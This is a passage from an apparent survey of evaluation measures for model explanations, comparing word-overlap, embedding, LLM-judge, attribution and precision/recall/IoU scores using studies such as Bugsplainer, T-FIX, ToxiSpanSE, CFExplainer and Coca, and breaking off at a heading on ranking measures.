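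Exact matches probably account for most of the 33 points. If the figure is an average over individual explanations, as the smoothing suggests, exact matches contribute about 22 points and the other explanations score about 14 on average. Many of the exact matches may occur because commit messages repeat. NNGen, an older tool in the comparison, can only copy the message of the most similar earlier change, yet its copies matched the reference exactly in 14% of cases.

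Bugsplainer's BLEU score fell to 17.16 on projects absent from the training data. Mahbub and colleagues compared 385 explanations with their references by hand and found that a substantial number were more precise than the developer's message or phrased the same thing differently. In one case, the developer wrote about "fixing incorrect message for IncompleteRead" and Bugsplainer proposed improving the message in a named part of IncompleteRead. The researchers judged the explanation accurate and more precise than the reference, but its BLEU score was 11.

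In another of their examples, a program crashed when it tried to process an empty response from a lyrics website. Bugsplainer wrote "fix crash when lyrics not found", which they considered accurate. A tool called CommitGen wrote "Small bug fix for error handling", which they considered unhelpful. Each explanation has six words and shares two with the developer's 17-word message ("fix" and "crash" for Bugsplainer, "bug" and "fix" for CommitGen), so both have a ROUGE-1 score of 0.17. Every reference in this dataset contains some form of "fix" or "solve", so a model can often match one word by including "fix", whatever the bug is.

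Official records are more detailed than commit messages. *Silent Vulnerable Dependency Alert Prediction with Vulnerability Key Aspect Explanation* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2023) studied silent fixes, in which the maintainers of open-source software repair a vulnerability without announcing it. Their model generates four phrases from each change, describing the vulnerability's type, its root cause, how an attacker could use it and its possible impact.

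The references came from the descriptions later published in the National Vulnerability Database. When a description lacked one of the four aspects, Sun and colleagues took the missing aspect from IBM's X-Force database. They used language models to extract the phrases, but this was unreliable (F1 scores between 0.66 and 0.90). Two of the researchers therefore checked the phrases from 4,432 reports, with an inter-rater agreement (kappa) of 0.82, and a third helped settle disagreements. The final dataset linked 8,946 fixes to these phrases.

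The table compares ROUGE-1 scores, multiplied by 100, for two of the five models tested. CodeBERT was trained on a large amount of code before this task, but the LSTM, an older type of neural network, was not.

| Aspect | Average words in the reference | CodeBERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability type | 2.7 | 45.3 | 11.6 |
| Root cause | 6.6 | 32.8 | 21.1 |
| Attack vector | 6.9 | 36.1 | 35.4 |
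| Impact | 8.3 | 35.2 | 20.4 |

The LSTM was far behind on type but almost level on attack vector. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the many reference attack vectors that came from X-Force, which often uses general phrases such as "sending specially-crafted files". A model that has learned a few stock phrases can score well against such references, so similar scores do not show that both models understood the attack.

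The references are also short, at three to eight words, so word order adds almost no information. CodeBERT's ROUGE-L scores are all within one point of its ROUGE-1 scores. A single word can also change a score a lot. "Integer overflow" scores 0.5 against "buffer overflow", although they are different flaws, while "out-of-bounds write" scores zero even though it describes what a buffer overflow usually does.

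Some of the measured agreement may come from copying the developer's commit message. One message, "Fixed out of bounds error in SpliceImage", names the vulnerability type. CodeBERT scored 43.9 on vulnerability type from the commit message alone, close to its 45.3 with the message and all the code. The code mattered more for root causes, where CodeBERT scored 28.2 from the message alone. *Key Aspect Prediction for Silent Vulnerability Fixes via Semantic Augmentation* (He, Han and Zhang) criticises earlier work on this task for overlooking how little commit messages express and how varied the purposes of code changes are.

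Full vulnerability descriptions contain information that has little to do with the cause of the flaw. *Learning to Locate and Describe Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents VulTeller, a model trained to find the vulnerable statements in a C or C++ function and describe the vulnerability in a sentence. The dataset contains each function's vulnerable lines and a description. The paper evaluates VulTeller's descriptions with automatic measures and human raters, and reports that it outperformed existing approaches.

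Their leading example is an 18-line function from the Linux kernel. Line 3 calculates a size that can exceed the largest number its variable can hold. The reference description is 24 words long, and the first nine give the names of the function and file and the affected kernel versions. Only the last part mentions the integer overflow and the resulting out-of-bounds write. A measure that counts matching words would give considerable credit to an explanation that named the right file and version but the wrong flaw. It would also mark down a correct diagnosis that omitted the file and version, although the version cannot be inferred from the code.

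Writing references specifically for the task avoids this. *Demystifying Faulty Code with LLM* (2024) studies fault localisation (finding the lines responsible for a failure) and suggests that earlier work lacked datasets explaining why particular lines are faulty. Its researchers took faulty programs from an existing collection, Refactory, and wrote a step-by-step rationale for each faulty line by hand. They then asked a language model to reason step by step about why a line is faulty, using test results, a description of the code and a statistical ranking of suspicious lines.

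References like these address the right question, but they are expensive, and the people who write them may also evaluate the method. A rationale with several steps can also be worded in many more ways than a three-word label, so word overlap is less suitable for the references that contain the most reasoning.

### Comparing meaning with embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model calculates from a text. During training, the model adjusts its calculation so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare an explanation with a reference, a program calculates an embedding u for one and v for the other, and then takes their cosine similarity, as Hahn and colleagues did with attribution scores:

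similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists position by position and adds the results, and the denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors. The correct paraphrase of the buffer overflow would probably score much higher on this measure than on ROUGE, because "array" and "buffer" have similar embeddings, as do "written past" and "overflow".

Mahbub and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a model that produces embeddings of whole sentences. They chose it because an earlier study found that its similarity scores correlated better with human judgments than the other measures tested. On unfamiliar projects, Bugsplainer's embedding similarity fell by 19%, from 55.76 to 44.98 on a scale of 0 to 100, while its BLEU score fell by 48%. This fits their finding that many explanations conveyed similar information in different words.

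Mahbub and colleagues also asked 20 developers to rate explanations of 15 bugs on a five-point scale, and defined accuracy as giving the same facts as the reference. The developers saw the reference but not which tool had produced each explanation. The ratings therefore measure agreement with the same references that the automatic scores used.

| Tool | BLEU | Embedding similarity | Exact matches | Rated accuracy (1 to 5) |
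|---|---|---|---|---|
| pyflakes (fixed rules) | 0.49 | 5.68 | 0% | 1.84 |
| CommitGen | 9.94 | 35.39 | 1% | 2.18 |
| NNGen | 24.16 | 47.33 | 14% | 2.65 |
| CodeT5 | 26.19 | 54.52 | 9% | 2.84 |
| Bugsplainer | 32.90 | 55.22 | 18% | 4.07 |

BLEU and embedding similarity put the five tools in the same order as the developers did, but the gaps between the tools are very different. In embedding similarity, Bugsplainer scores less than one point higher than CodeT5, a general language model for code that Mahbub and colleagues trained on the same bugs. The developers rated Bugsplainer 1.2 points higher than CodeT5 on a scale that spans only four points. Part of the difference may come from the sample, because the developers rated explanations of only 15 bugs and the automatic scores cover the whole test set.

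Another likely reason is that embeddings reflect the topic of a sentence more strongly than whether its claim is true. For the crash in the lyrics program, CodeT5 wrote "Don't try to get lyrics if we are licensed". This has the same subject as the reference, but the bug had nothing to do with licences. The wrong explanation of the buffer overflow could score higher for the same reason, since a missing null check and a missing bounds check both leave a program exposed to bad input.

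Exact matches also raise these averages, because each has a similarity of 100. Without them, the averages work out to about 45 for Bugsplainer and 50 for CodeT5, so CodeT5's remaining explanations were closer to the reference on average.

Embedding scores are also hard to interpret on their own. Pyflakes scored low because it produced no message in 92% of cases. CommitGen scored 35 with explanations that Mahbub and colleagues describe as generic and uninformative, so a score of 35 does not mean that about a third of the content was right. Researchers who report an embedding score should therefore include the score of a generic sentence for comparison. The score also depends on the model that computes the embeddings, and it does not show which part of an explanation disagrees with the reference.

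### Scoring claims with a language model

A language model can compare an explanation with a reference one claim at a time, and the reference doesn't have to be a text about the particular case. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, Jin and colleagues (2025) used lists of criteria that experts apply when they perform a task. They call agreement with these criteria expert alignment and distinguish it from plausibility, which they define as seeming reasonable to an average observer. Expert alignment is still a form of coherence, with experts' knowledge as the reference.

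T-FIX covers seven tasks, with 100 examples each. To draw up the criteria for a task, Havaldar and colleagues first had o3, an OpenAI model, search the literature and propose a list with citations, to avoid relying too heavily on one person's views. A specialist then removed incorrect items, added missing ones and revised the list until it reflected what others in the field would accept. One criterion for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that being over 65 makes rapid progression much more likely.

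With this approach, one list serves every example of a task, so nobody has to annotate individual cases. But only one specialist worked on each list, which Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The specialist also started from the model's proposal, and people who check a list may overlook missing items that they would have included in their own.

GPT-4o scores an explanation in three stages. It first breaks the text into self-contained claims. It then removes claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help explain the prediction. Finally, it matches each remaining claim with the closest criterion and labels the match complete, partial or none, for 1, 0.5 or 0 points. The explanation's score is the average over all claims, with removed claims counted as 0.

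Havaldar and colleagues give the example of an explanation that a patient is at high risk of sepsis because the patient is 37 years old, has high glucose and low blood pressure, and looks distressed. Low blood pressure is a standard criterion and would count as complete (1). Glucose and visible distress are poor indicators and would each count as none (0). They say that the claim about age may count as partial (0.5), because it addresses the right criterion with the wrong value. The score would then be (0.5 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.375. The half point for age is questionable, because being 37 suggests a lower risk under the criterion, but the explanation presents it as a reason for a higher one.

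The same procedure could score the buffer overflow example. The criteria might include checking lengths that come from outside and keeping writes within the reserved memory. Both claims in the correct paraphrase, that nobody checks the length and that data can go past the array, match these criteria. The claim about a missing null check matches neither. A language model that matched the claims correctly would rank the sentences in the right order, which none of the word-counting measures did.

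Havaldar and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o performed each stage on 35 explanations, five per task. Six doctoral students in machine learning scored its output, with two students per explanation, giving 1 point for correct, 0.5 for borderline and 0 for incorrect.

| Stage | Items judged | Average accuracy | Kappa between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the text into claims | 35 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
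| Removing irrelevant claims | 295 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Matching claims with criteria | 211 | 0.92 | 0.41 |

The accuracy figures are high, but the students often disagreed about which outputs were wrong. Kappa tends to be low when almost every item gets the same label, so the disagreement may concern a small number of claims. A more serious weakness is that the students were not specialists in medicine or astronomy, and they judged labels GPT-4o had already chosen. However, the specialists reviewed 10 to 20 claims each in interviews and largely agreed with the labels. Agreement was somewhat lower in medicine, where splitting up a statement about several symptoms sometimes turned a complete match into a partial one.

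Havaldar and colleagues then scored explanations from four models: GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much stronger models have since succeeded all four, so the results are more useful for understanding the measure than for judging current systems. The table gives the lowest and highest of the four models' average scores when the prompt asked only for an answer and an explanation.

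| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring properties of the universe from maps of matter | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Classifying supernovae and similar objects | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Rating the politeness of a conversation | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Identifying the emotion in a comment | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Finding safe places to cut in gallbladder surgery | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting cardiac arrest | 0.43 | 0.46 |
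| Predicting sepsis | 0.53 | 0.56 |

These scores are low partly because claims that fail the relevance check receive 0 points. On average, 28% of the claims failed, so a typical explanation could score at most about 0.72. At that rate, a score of 0.55 means the claims that passed averaged about 0.76. An explanation can therefore lose points for repeating its prediction or adding background, even when every reason it gives is one a specialist would give.

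An explanation's score doesn't fall when it omits criteria, so one that makes a single well-matched claim gets a perfect score. Havaldar and colleagues consider coverage meaningless for a single explanation, since a good one usually mentions only three to five criteria. They instead measured how evenly GPT-4o used the criteria across a whole dataset, and concluded that models do better when they use the criteria more evenly. The evidence is mixed, because they list supernova classification among the tasks with uneven coverage and poor performance, but GPT-4o had its highest alignment score on that task.

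Prompting a model to reason step by step, question its own reasoning or divide the problem into smaller questions did not reliably improve the scores. Alignment was only weakly related to whether the model's answers were correct. Evidently, a model can reach the right answer with reasons that specialists would not use, or cite the right criteria and still get the answer wrong.

Using GPT-4o to judge its own explanations creates a conflict of interest. The results show no clear sign of favouritism, since GPT-4o scored lowest of the four models on three of the seven tasks. Havaldar and colleagues also rescored three of the datasets with Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller open model as judges, and the rankings stayed consistent. But judges that agree can share weaknesses, such as accepting fluent text that sounds expert.

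### Adding up attribution scores

Attribution scores need a different calculation, because they contain no words to compare. The simplest is the share of weight on the reference:

share = sum of the scores of the marked lines / sum of all scores

Annotator A marked lines 3, 6 and 7 of the example function, which have scores of 30, 15 and 8. These lines have a 53% share of the total score of 100. An explanation that gave every line the same score would give them a 30% share, because A marked three of the ten lines. The explanation therefore puts about 1.8 times as much weight on A's lines as equal scores would.

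The comparison with equal scores matters because the share grows with the size of the reference. If A had marked all ten lines, every explanation would get 100%. If the reference came from a patch that changed only line 5, the share would be 20%, twice the 10% that equal scores would give. Relative to the size of the reference, the explanation agrees slightly better with the patch than with A.

This measure needs no cutoff, unlike a count of selected lines. It also works with the graded labels described earlier, which gave lines 3 and 6 a weight of 1 and lines 5 and 7 a weight of 0.5. Multiplying each score by its label and adding the results gives 30 + 15 + 10 + 4 = 59%, halfway between the share for A's marks and the 65% for B's.

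Negative scores complicate the calculation. Suppose that line 4 had a score of −10 instead of 1, meaning that it made the detector less likely to flag the function. The result is 60% if we divide by the plain sum of all scores, 54% if we ignore the negative score, and 49% if we treat it as positive. A researcher who wants to know where the explanation places any influence should treat negative scores as positive, while one who only wants reasons for the flag should ignore them.

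An explanation can also get a high share without covering the whole flaw. One with all 100 points on line 3 would score 100%, even though A considered lines 6 and 7 part of the flaw too. If A had spread 100 points over the lines, say 40 on line 3, 40 on line 6 and 20 on line 7, a researcher could instead take the smaller of A's points and the explanation's points for each line and add these up. The original explanation would still score 53%, while the one with only line 3 would drop to 40%.

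Few references contain such graded points, but records of human attention can supply them. Cao and colleagues include in this family a 2024 study in which Kou and colleagues tested whether language models that generate code pay attention to the same things as human programmers. When both the explanation and the reference have graded scores, a researcher can also calculate the correlation between them. But matching human attention is not the same as being judged a good explanation, as the PASTA ratings of heatmaps showed.

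## Scoring each part of an explanation as right or wrong

A developer who opens the flagged function has to decide which lines to read, and can't decide from knowing only that 53% of the weight is on the right lines. Classification-based measures instead treat an explanation as a list of lines to read and compare it with the lines marked in the reference.

Four of the eight papers that Cao and colleagues place in this family score selected statements or words in this way. The other four score predicted categories or rules, and it is less clear that their scores measure coherence.

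### Turning scores into a selection

The simplest cutoff for attribution scores selects the k highest-scoring lines, for a fixed k. In the example, k = 3 selects lines 3, 5 and 6. The developer then has the same number of lines to read for every explanation, but k stays the same however large the flaw is. If the reference marks only one line and k = 5, at least four of the selected lines are wrong, however good the scores are.

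A threshold selects every line whose score reaches a set value. In the example, a threshold of 10 points selects lines 2, 3, 5 and 6. The number of lines selected varies with the explanation and can be zero. A good threshold for one function may be useless for another. If the scores sum to 100, the average line has 10 points in a 10-line function but only 1 in a 100-line function.

A researcher can also select the highest-scoring lines until they hold a chosen share of the total points. Reaching 60% takes the top three lines, which hold 65 points, and reaching 80% takes the top five, which hold 83. This rule selects fewer lines when the points are concentrated in a few of them. If line 3 had 90 of the 100 points, it would be the only line selected at 80%. An explanation that spreads its points evenly gets a long selection, which will usually include many wrong lines.

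### Counting the lines

Comparing a selection with the reference gives four counts. A true positive (TP) is a line that is both selected and marked, and a false positive (FP) is selected but not marked. A false negative (FN) is marked but not selected, and a true negative (TN) is neither. The usual measures combine these counts:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / all lines

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

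IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

F1 combines precision and recall with the formula used for ROUGE-1. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of lines that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in at least one. According to DFKI, IoU is the typical choice for comparing the highlighted region of an image with a box or outline.

Annotator A marked lines 3, 6 and 7. The explanation's top three lines are 3, 5 and 6, so lines 3 and 6 are true positives, line 5 is a false positive, and line 7 is a false negative. The other six lines are true negatives. The table gives the results for several cutoffs.

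| Selection | TP | FP | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Top 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Top 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Top 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Top 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
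| All ten lines | 3 | 7 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

The first and last rows need no explanation. The other rows all use the same explanation, but F1 ranges from 0.40 to 0.75 depending on the cutoff. With k = 2, it is lower than for selecting the whole function. Readers therefore need to know the cutoff to interpret a reported F1.

Adding lines to the selection never lowers recall, but it can raise or lower precision. The two are equal whenever the selection has as many lines as the reference, as with the top three here. F1 is highest for the top five, but a researcher who chose k = 5 after seeing this table would have used the reference to improve the explanation's score. The researcher should instead choose k using other functions, or based on how many lines a developer is willing to read.

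F1 and IoU always rank two explanations of the same function in the same order, because IoU = F1 / (2 − F1). But their averages over many functions can produce different rankings. Suppose one explainer is perfect on one function and completely wrong on another, while a second has an F1 of 0.60 on both. The second has the better average F1 (0.60 against 0.50), but the first has the better average IoU (0.50 against 0.43). IoU gives partial matches lower scores than F1 does, so averaging it favours explainers that are sometimes exactly right.

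Accuracy is a poor measure when few lines matter. An explanation that selects nothing still has an accuracy of 0.70, because it correctly leaves out the seven lines that A left unmarked. If the function had 90 more unmarked lines, selecting nothing would have an accuracy of 0.97 and selecting the top three would have 0.98, so accuracy would barely distinguish a useless explanation from a fairly good one. Precision, recall, F1 and IoU for the top three would not change, because none of them counts true negatives.

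### Toxic words in code reviews

An empty selection also makes precision undefined, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Researchers have to decide how to handle such cases, and their decision can affect the results considerably.

*ToxiSpanSE* (Sarker, Sultana and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that marks the toxic words in code review comments, which developers write about each other's changes, so that a moderator doesn't have to search a long paragraph for them. The study used 19,651 comments from earlier work, which had labelled 3,757 of them as toxic. Two annotators independently marked the toxic words in the toxic comments. Their agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81), but they still disagreed at least partly about 928 comments and settled these by discussion.

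The model gives each word a probability of being toxic and selects the words above a threshold. Many text classifiers use a threshold of 0.5. Sarker and colleagues instead tried every value from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01 on validation data separate from the training and test data. For RoBERTa, the best of the five language models they trained, a threshold of 0.12 gave the highest F1. They rotated the data through ten rounds, so many comments were probably used for validation in one round and testing in another. This is unlikely to have mattered much, because F1 was the same for any threshold between 0.08 and 0.18.

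Empty selections were scored using a rule from an earlier competition on finding toxic words. Precision and recall are both 1 if the selection and the reference are both empty, and both 0 if only one of them is. Raising the threshold for selecting words usually raises precision, because only the most confident choices remain. Under this rule, however, precision fell along with recall, probably because more toxic sentences had no selected words and so received a 0.

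The rule also rewards a model for selecting nothing. Only 5,465 of the 39,438 sentences in the dataset contain a toxic word, so a model that never selected anything would average 0.86 over all sentences. Sarker and colleagues avoided this by reporting toxic and non-toxic sentences separately.

| Method | Precision, toxic | Recall, toxic | F1, toxic | F1, non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a list of 167 words | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
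| RoBERTa, threshold 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

RoBERTa found many toxic words that the list missed, but it also raised more false alarms. It made errors on 3,406 sentences, 2,226 of which were harmless sentences where it marked a word as toxic. One of these contained "WTF", which was the name of a software library.

Some errors on toxic sentences matter less than their effect on the scores. In one comment, the annotators marked a swear word together with the "Oh" and the comma before it, and the model marked only the swear word. Its recall was 0.33, although the missing "Oh" and comma would have made no difference to a moderator. Counting words separately gives partial credit, but it also treats every marked word as equally important.

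### Explainers for vulnerability detectors

Scores for vulnerability explainers are much lower. *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared seven explainers on four detectors. The detectors are graph neural networks, which process a function as a network of statements linked by their dependencies. Each explainer selected eight links, and the statements joined by those links formed the explanation.

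Six of the explainers look for the parts that contributed most to the detector's flag. The seventh, Chu and colleagues' own CFExplainer, searches for the smallest set of links whose removal would make the detector stop flagging the function. In the example function, it might select the link that carries the unchecked length from line 3 to line 6.

As their reference, Chu and colleagues used the lines that a patch deleted or changed, taken from the Big-Vul dataset. They scored only vulnerable functions that the detector had flagged correctly. In using patches this way, they followed earlier studies, including a 2023 comparison of explainers by Hu and colleagues. They also drew on that comparison for the competing explainers' settings.

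Across the 28 combinations of explainer and detector, precision was between 11% and 14%, recall between 23% and 46%, and F1 between 13% and 19%. At best, about one in seven selected statements was a line that the patch had changed. The cutoff of eight links probably explains part of the low precision. Eight links can connect as many as 16 statements. In a single chain they connect nine, so if the patch changed two lines, precision could not exceed 22%.

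CFExplainer had the highest F1 on three of the four detectors, but by at most 0.6 percentage points. On the fourth, an older method called GNNExplainer was slightly ahead. Chu and colleagues report a 17% relative improvement in F1 for one detector, measured against the average of the six competitors. On that detector, CFExplainer's F1 was 17.8% and the best competitor's was 17.3%.

They also report an "accuracy" of up to 61%, which differs from the accuracy defined above. It is the share of explanations that contain the changed lines. This must mean at least one changed line, because CFExplainer had an accuracy of 61% but an average recall of 43% on the same detector. If it meant all the changed lines, recall would be at least 61%. An explanation that selected the whole function would score 100% on this measure whenever the patch changed an existing line.

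Average F1 scores can also mislead because there are two legitimate ways to calculate them, and the results of one shouldn't be compared with the results of the other. Chu and colleagues calculated F1 for each function and then averaged, which gave CFExplainer 18% on that detector. Calculating F1 from its average precision and recall would give 21%.

Chu and colleagues call these measures "vulnerability-oriented". They add a "model-oriented" measure of correctness, the share of explanations whose removal changes the detector's decision. CFExplainer scored highest on it for all four detectors. This is less surprising than its small lead on agreement with patches, because CFExplainer searches for removals that change the decision.

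The same formulas can also measure continuity. Cao and colleagues found that Hu and colleagues did this with the Dice coefficient, which is identical to F1 for two sets of lines. In this case, both sets are explanations of similar functions, and neither is a reference.

#### The effect of the number of statements

Changing the size of an explanation can affect its score more than changing the explainer. *Vulnerability Detection with Fine-grained Interpretations* (2021) presents a detector called IVDetect and tests explanations of 1 to 10 statements. The table compares GNNExplainer with a gradient-based method.

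| Statements in the explanation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, GNNExplainer | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy, gradient method | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

The two methods never differ in accuracy by more than 0.11, whereas going from one statement to three raises the accuracy of either method by more than 0.4. The paper reports improvements of up to 400%, but the 400% figure is a rise from 0.01 to 0.05 for a single statement. Accuracy never falls as the explanation grows, which suggests that this measure, too, does not penalize extra statements. The paper uses five statements by default, and doubling that adds only 0.06 to GNNExplainer's accuracy.

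#### Changing the detector

*Coca* (Cao, Lo and colleagues, 2024) reports higher scores. Its method first retrains a detector on altered copies of each program that still do the same thing, for example with different variable names, so that superficial changes affect the detector's decisions less. It then looks for a small set of statements that is enough to make the detector flag the function, and without which the detector would not flag it.

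They tested the explanations on 10,000 correctly flagged samples from D2A, a dataset that marks the statements leading up to a flaw as well as the flaw itself. They consider these labels more reliable than the lines changed in a patch. The table gives average percentages. P2IM shortens a program as far as it can while the detector still flags it. Here, P2IM and Coca's own explainer both explain a detector called ReVeal, while IVDetect and mVulPreter use their own detectors.

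| Explainer | Training of the detector | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mVulPreter | Ordinary | 26 | 29 | 23 |
| IVDetect | Ordinary | 33 | 24 | 17 |
| IVDetect | Coca | 40 | 32 | 25 |
| P2IM | Ordinary | 31 | 46 | 29 |
| P2IM | Coca | 41 | 56 | 36 |
| Coca's explainer | Ordinary | 36 | 53 | 34 |
| Coca's explainer | Coca | 50 | 58 | 45 |

Retraining the detector raised the precision of Coca's explainer by 14 points. Replacing P2IM with Coca's explainer on the retrained detector raised precision by 9 points. As with the PASTA ratings, the score depends on both the explained model and the explainer, so comparisons of explainers should use the same detector. The cutoff also affects the comparison with IVDetect and mVulPreter, because the researchers limited explanations from both to five statements, while P2IM and Coca determined their own number.

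Some explainers trade precision for recall. On the retrained ReVeal, GNNExplainer had a precision of 23% and a recall of 47%, while a variant that looks for the smallest change that removes the flag had a precision of 39% and a recall of 35%. GNNExplainer looks for enough statements to preserve the flag, which tends to produce a longer list than looking for the smallest change. A security analyst who must not miss part of a flaw might prefer the longer list, although about three quarters of it is wrong.

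One of the paper's examples is a 16-line function from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The reference marks lines 7, 9 and 13, and Coca selected lines 7, 8, 9, 11 and 13. Three of Coca's five lines are marked, so its precision is 3/5, or 60%. It found all three marked lines, so its recall is 3/3, or 100%. The paper describes the 60% as recall, but its own formulas make it precision, so the paper understates Coca's recall.

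GNNExplainer's precision was 18% to 23% in this study and 12% to 14% in Chu and colleagues' comparison. The different references probably explain some of this gap, because the path to a flaw may include more statements than a patch changes. The detectors and explanation sizes also differed, so the figures don't show that GNNExplainer worked better in one study than in the other.

### Features that indicate a network attack

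The same measures work for explanations that select features of an input instead of lines of code. In *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics*, Alquliti, Karafili and Kang (2025) applied them to intrusion detection systems, which look for attacks in network traffic. They trained three models on the public dataset CICIDS2017 and used SHAP to score how much each traffic feature influenced a prediction.

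The reference is a set of features for each type of attack. Alquliti and colleagues derived these sets from two public catalogues maintained by the organisation MITRE. ATT&CK describes attackers' techniques, and D3FEND describes defences, including what analysts should look for. As with the lists of criteria in T-FIX, the same set applies to every attack of a type, so it can't reflect differences between those attacks.

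They define three measures that compare E, the k highest-scoring features, with F, the expected features for the attack:

feature alignment precision = |E ∩ F| / |E|

feature alignment recall = |E ∩ F| / |F|

feature alignment F1 = 2 × |E ∩ F| / (|E| + |F|)

The vertical bars mean the number of features in a set, and E ∩ F contains the features in both E and F. These are ordinary precision, recall and F1. The study contributes the choice of reference and the reporting of scores at three levels, for one input, one type of attack, and the whole dataset. The dataset score weights each type of attack equally, however many examples it has.

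The table compares a plain deep neural network (DNN) with a CNN-BiLSTM, a network designed to recognise patterns across neighbouring features and over time.

| k | DNN precision | DNN recall | DNN F1 | CNN-BiLSTM precision | CNN-BiLSTM recall | CNN-BiLSTM F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
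| 40 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.32 |

The third model, a random forest (a large set of decision trees), had the lowest F1 at every k. The DNN scored well above the CNN-BiLSTM with five features but below it with 40, so the DNN would be the better choice for an analyst who reads only the first few features.

The number of expected features also limits precision and recall. Alquliti and colleagues expected ten features for denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic. For these attacks, recall cannot exceed 0.50 with k = 5, and precision cannot exceed 0.25 with k = 40. Most other attack types had fewer expected features, so their maximum precision with k = 40 is lower.

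The catalogues listed no expected features for two types of attack, bots and infiltration, and the researchers report a recall of zero for both. Recall is strictly undefined when there are no expected features, and no explanation could have succeeded because a fixed k always selects some features. The researchers suggest that consistently low scores may mean the reference needs revision. This is sensible when the reference is empty, but in other cases, revising it until the scores improve would remove its value as an independent check.

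### When the explanation is itself a prediction

VulExplainer and CoLeFunDa, both from 2023, predict a category and present it as the explanation. VulExplainer predicts the type of vulnerability. According to Cao and colleagues, its evaluation used accuracy and weighted F1, an average of the F1 scores for each type that gives more weight to common types.

Rare types cause the same difficulty as rare lines. Suppose 90 of 100 vulnerable functions contain a buffer overflow and the other ten contain flaws of four other types. A model that labels every function "buffer overflow" has an accuracy of 0.90 and a weighted F1 of 0.85. The plain average of the five F1 scores is only 0.19, because the model never identifies the other four types.

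Such scores arguably measure ordinary task performance. A researcher would calculate them the same way for any classifier, and calling the labels explanations doesn't change the results. The model has also learned from the same kind of labels as those in the reference, so a high score mainly shows that the training worked. Nauta and colleagues exclude measures of the explained model's own predictions.

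Chu and colleagues make a related objection that models trained to predict which statements are vulnerable don't explain why those statements are vulnerable. *Coca* also treats these models as an alternative to explaining an existing detector, and notes that training them requires large datasets with hand-labelled statements, which are scarce.

The argument for measuring the coherence of labels is that a label can agree or disagree with what experts know. A developer who sees "buffer overflow" next to a flagged function can check it against the code, as they could with highlighted lines. The label may be unrelated to how the detector reached its decision, but highlighted lines can have the same problem and still be coherent.

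The two answers are partly compatible. The label's accuracy always measures task performance, and it also measures coherence if developers receive the label as a reason for some other output, such as a flag. If the label is the only output, it has nothing to explain. Even when the label explains another output, comparing its score with an attribution method's would be unfair, because most attribution methods have never been trained on the reference.

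ToxiSpanSE raises the same issue, even though it selects words. Sarker and colleagues define an explainable classifier as one that can pinpoint the words responsible for a toxic classification. Their model learned to do this from annotators' marks, and the words it selects are its output, so there is no separate decision for them to explain. Training on these marks probably accounts for much of the gap between its F1 of 0.88 and the vulnerability explainers' 0.13 to 0.19. Those explainers had to recover the patched lines from a detector that had learned only whether whole functions were vulnerable.

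Rules about a model's errors are harder to count as coherence. Cito and colleagues (2021) and Gesi and colleagues (2023) developed methods that find rules describing the inputs a model tends to get wrong. For the vulnerability detector, such a rule might be that it makes mistakes on functions longer than 200 lines. Suppose the detector misclassifies 100 of 1,000 functions, including 60 of the 80 that fit the rule. The rule's precision is then 60/80, or 0.75, and its recall is 60/100, or 0.60.

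The reference here is a record of the detector's mistakes. It depends on some human knowledge, because someone had to label the functions before a prediction could count as wrong. But it doesn't include anyone's beliefs about where the detector fails, so a rule that surprised every expert could still have perfect precision and recall. The scores are therefore closer to a measure of correctness, since they compare the rule with what the detector does. To measure coherence, a researcher could ask developers in advance which functions they expect the detector to get wrong, then compare the rules with their answers.

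## Scoring the order in which an explanation places its parts

A developer who follows an explanation of the ten-line function reads its lines from the highest score down until they find the flaw or give up. The precision and recall of a fixed selection don't depend on this order. The top three lines (3, 5 and 6) have an F1 of 0.67 against annotator A's marks whichever of them comes first. But if line 5 came first, the developer would start with a line that A left unmarked.

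Ranking-based measures account for the order. A researcher sorts the lines by score and finds the rank of each line that belongs to the reference. The explanation's order is 3, 5, 6, 2, 7, 1, 8, 10, 9, 4, so A's lines (3, 6 and 7) have ranks 1, 3 and 5.

### From the first hit to the whole list

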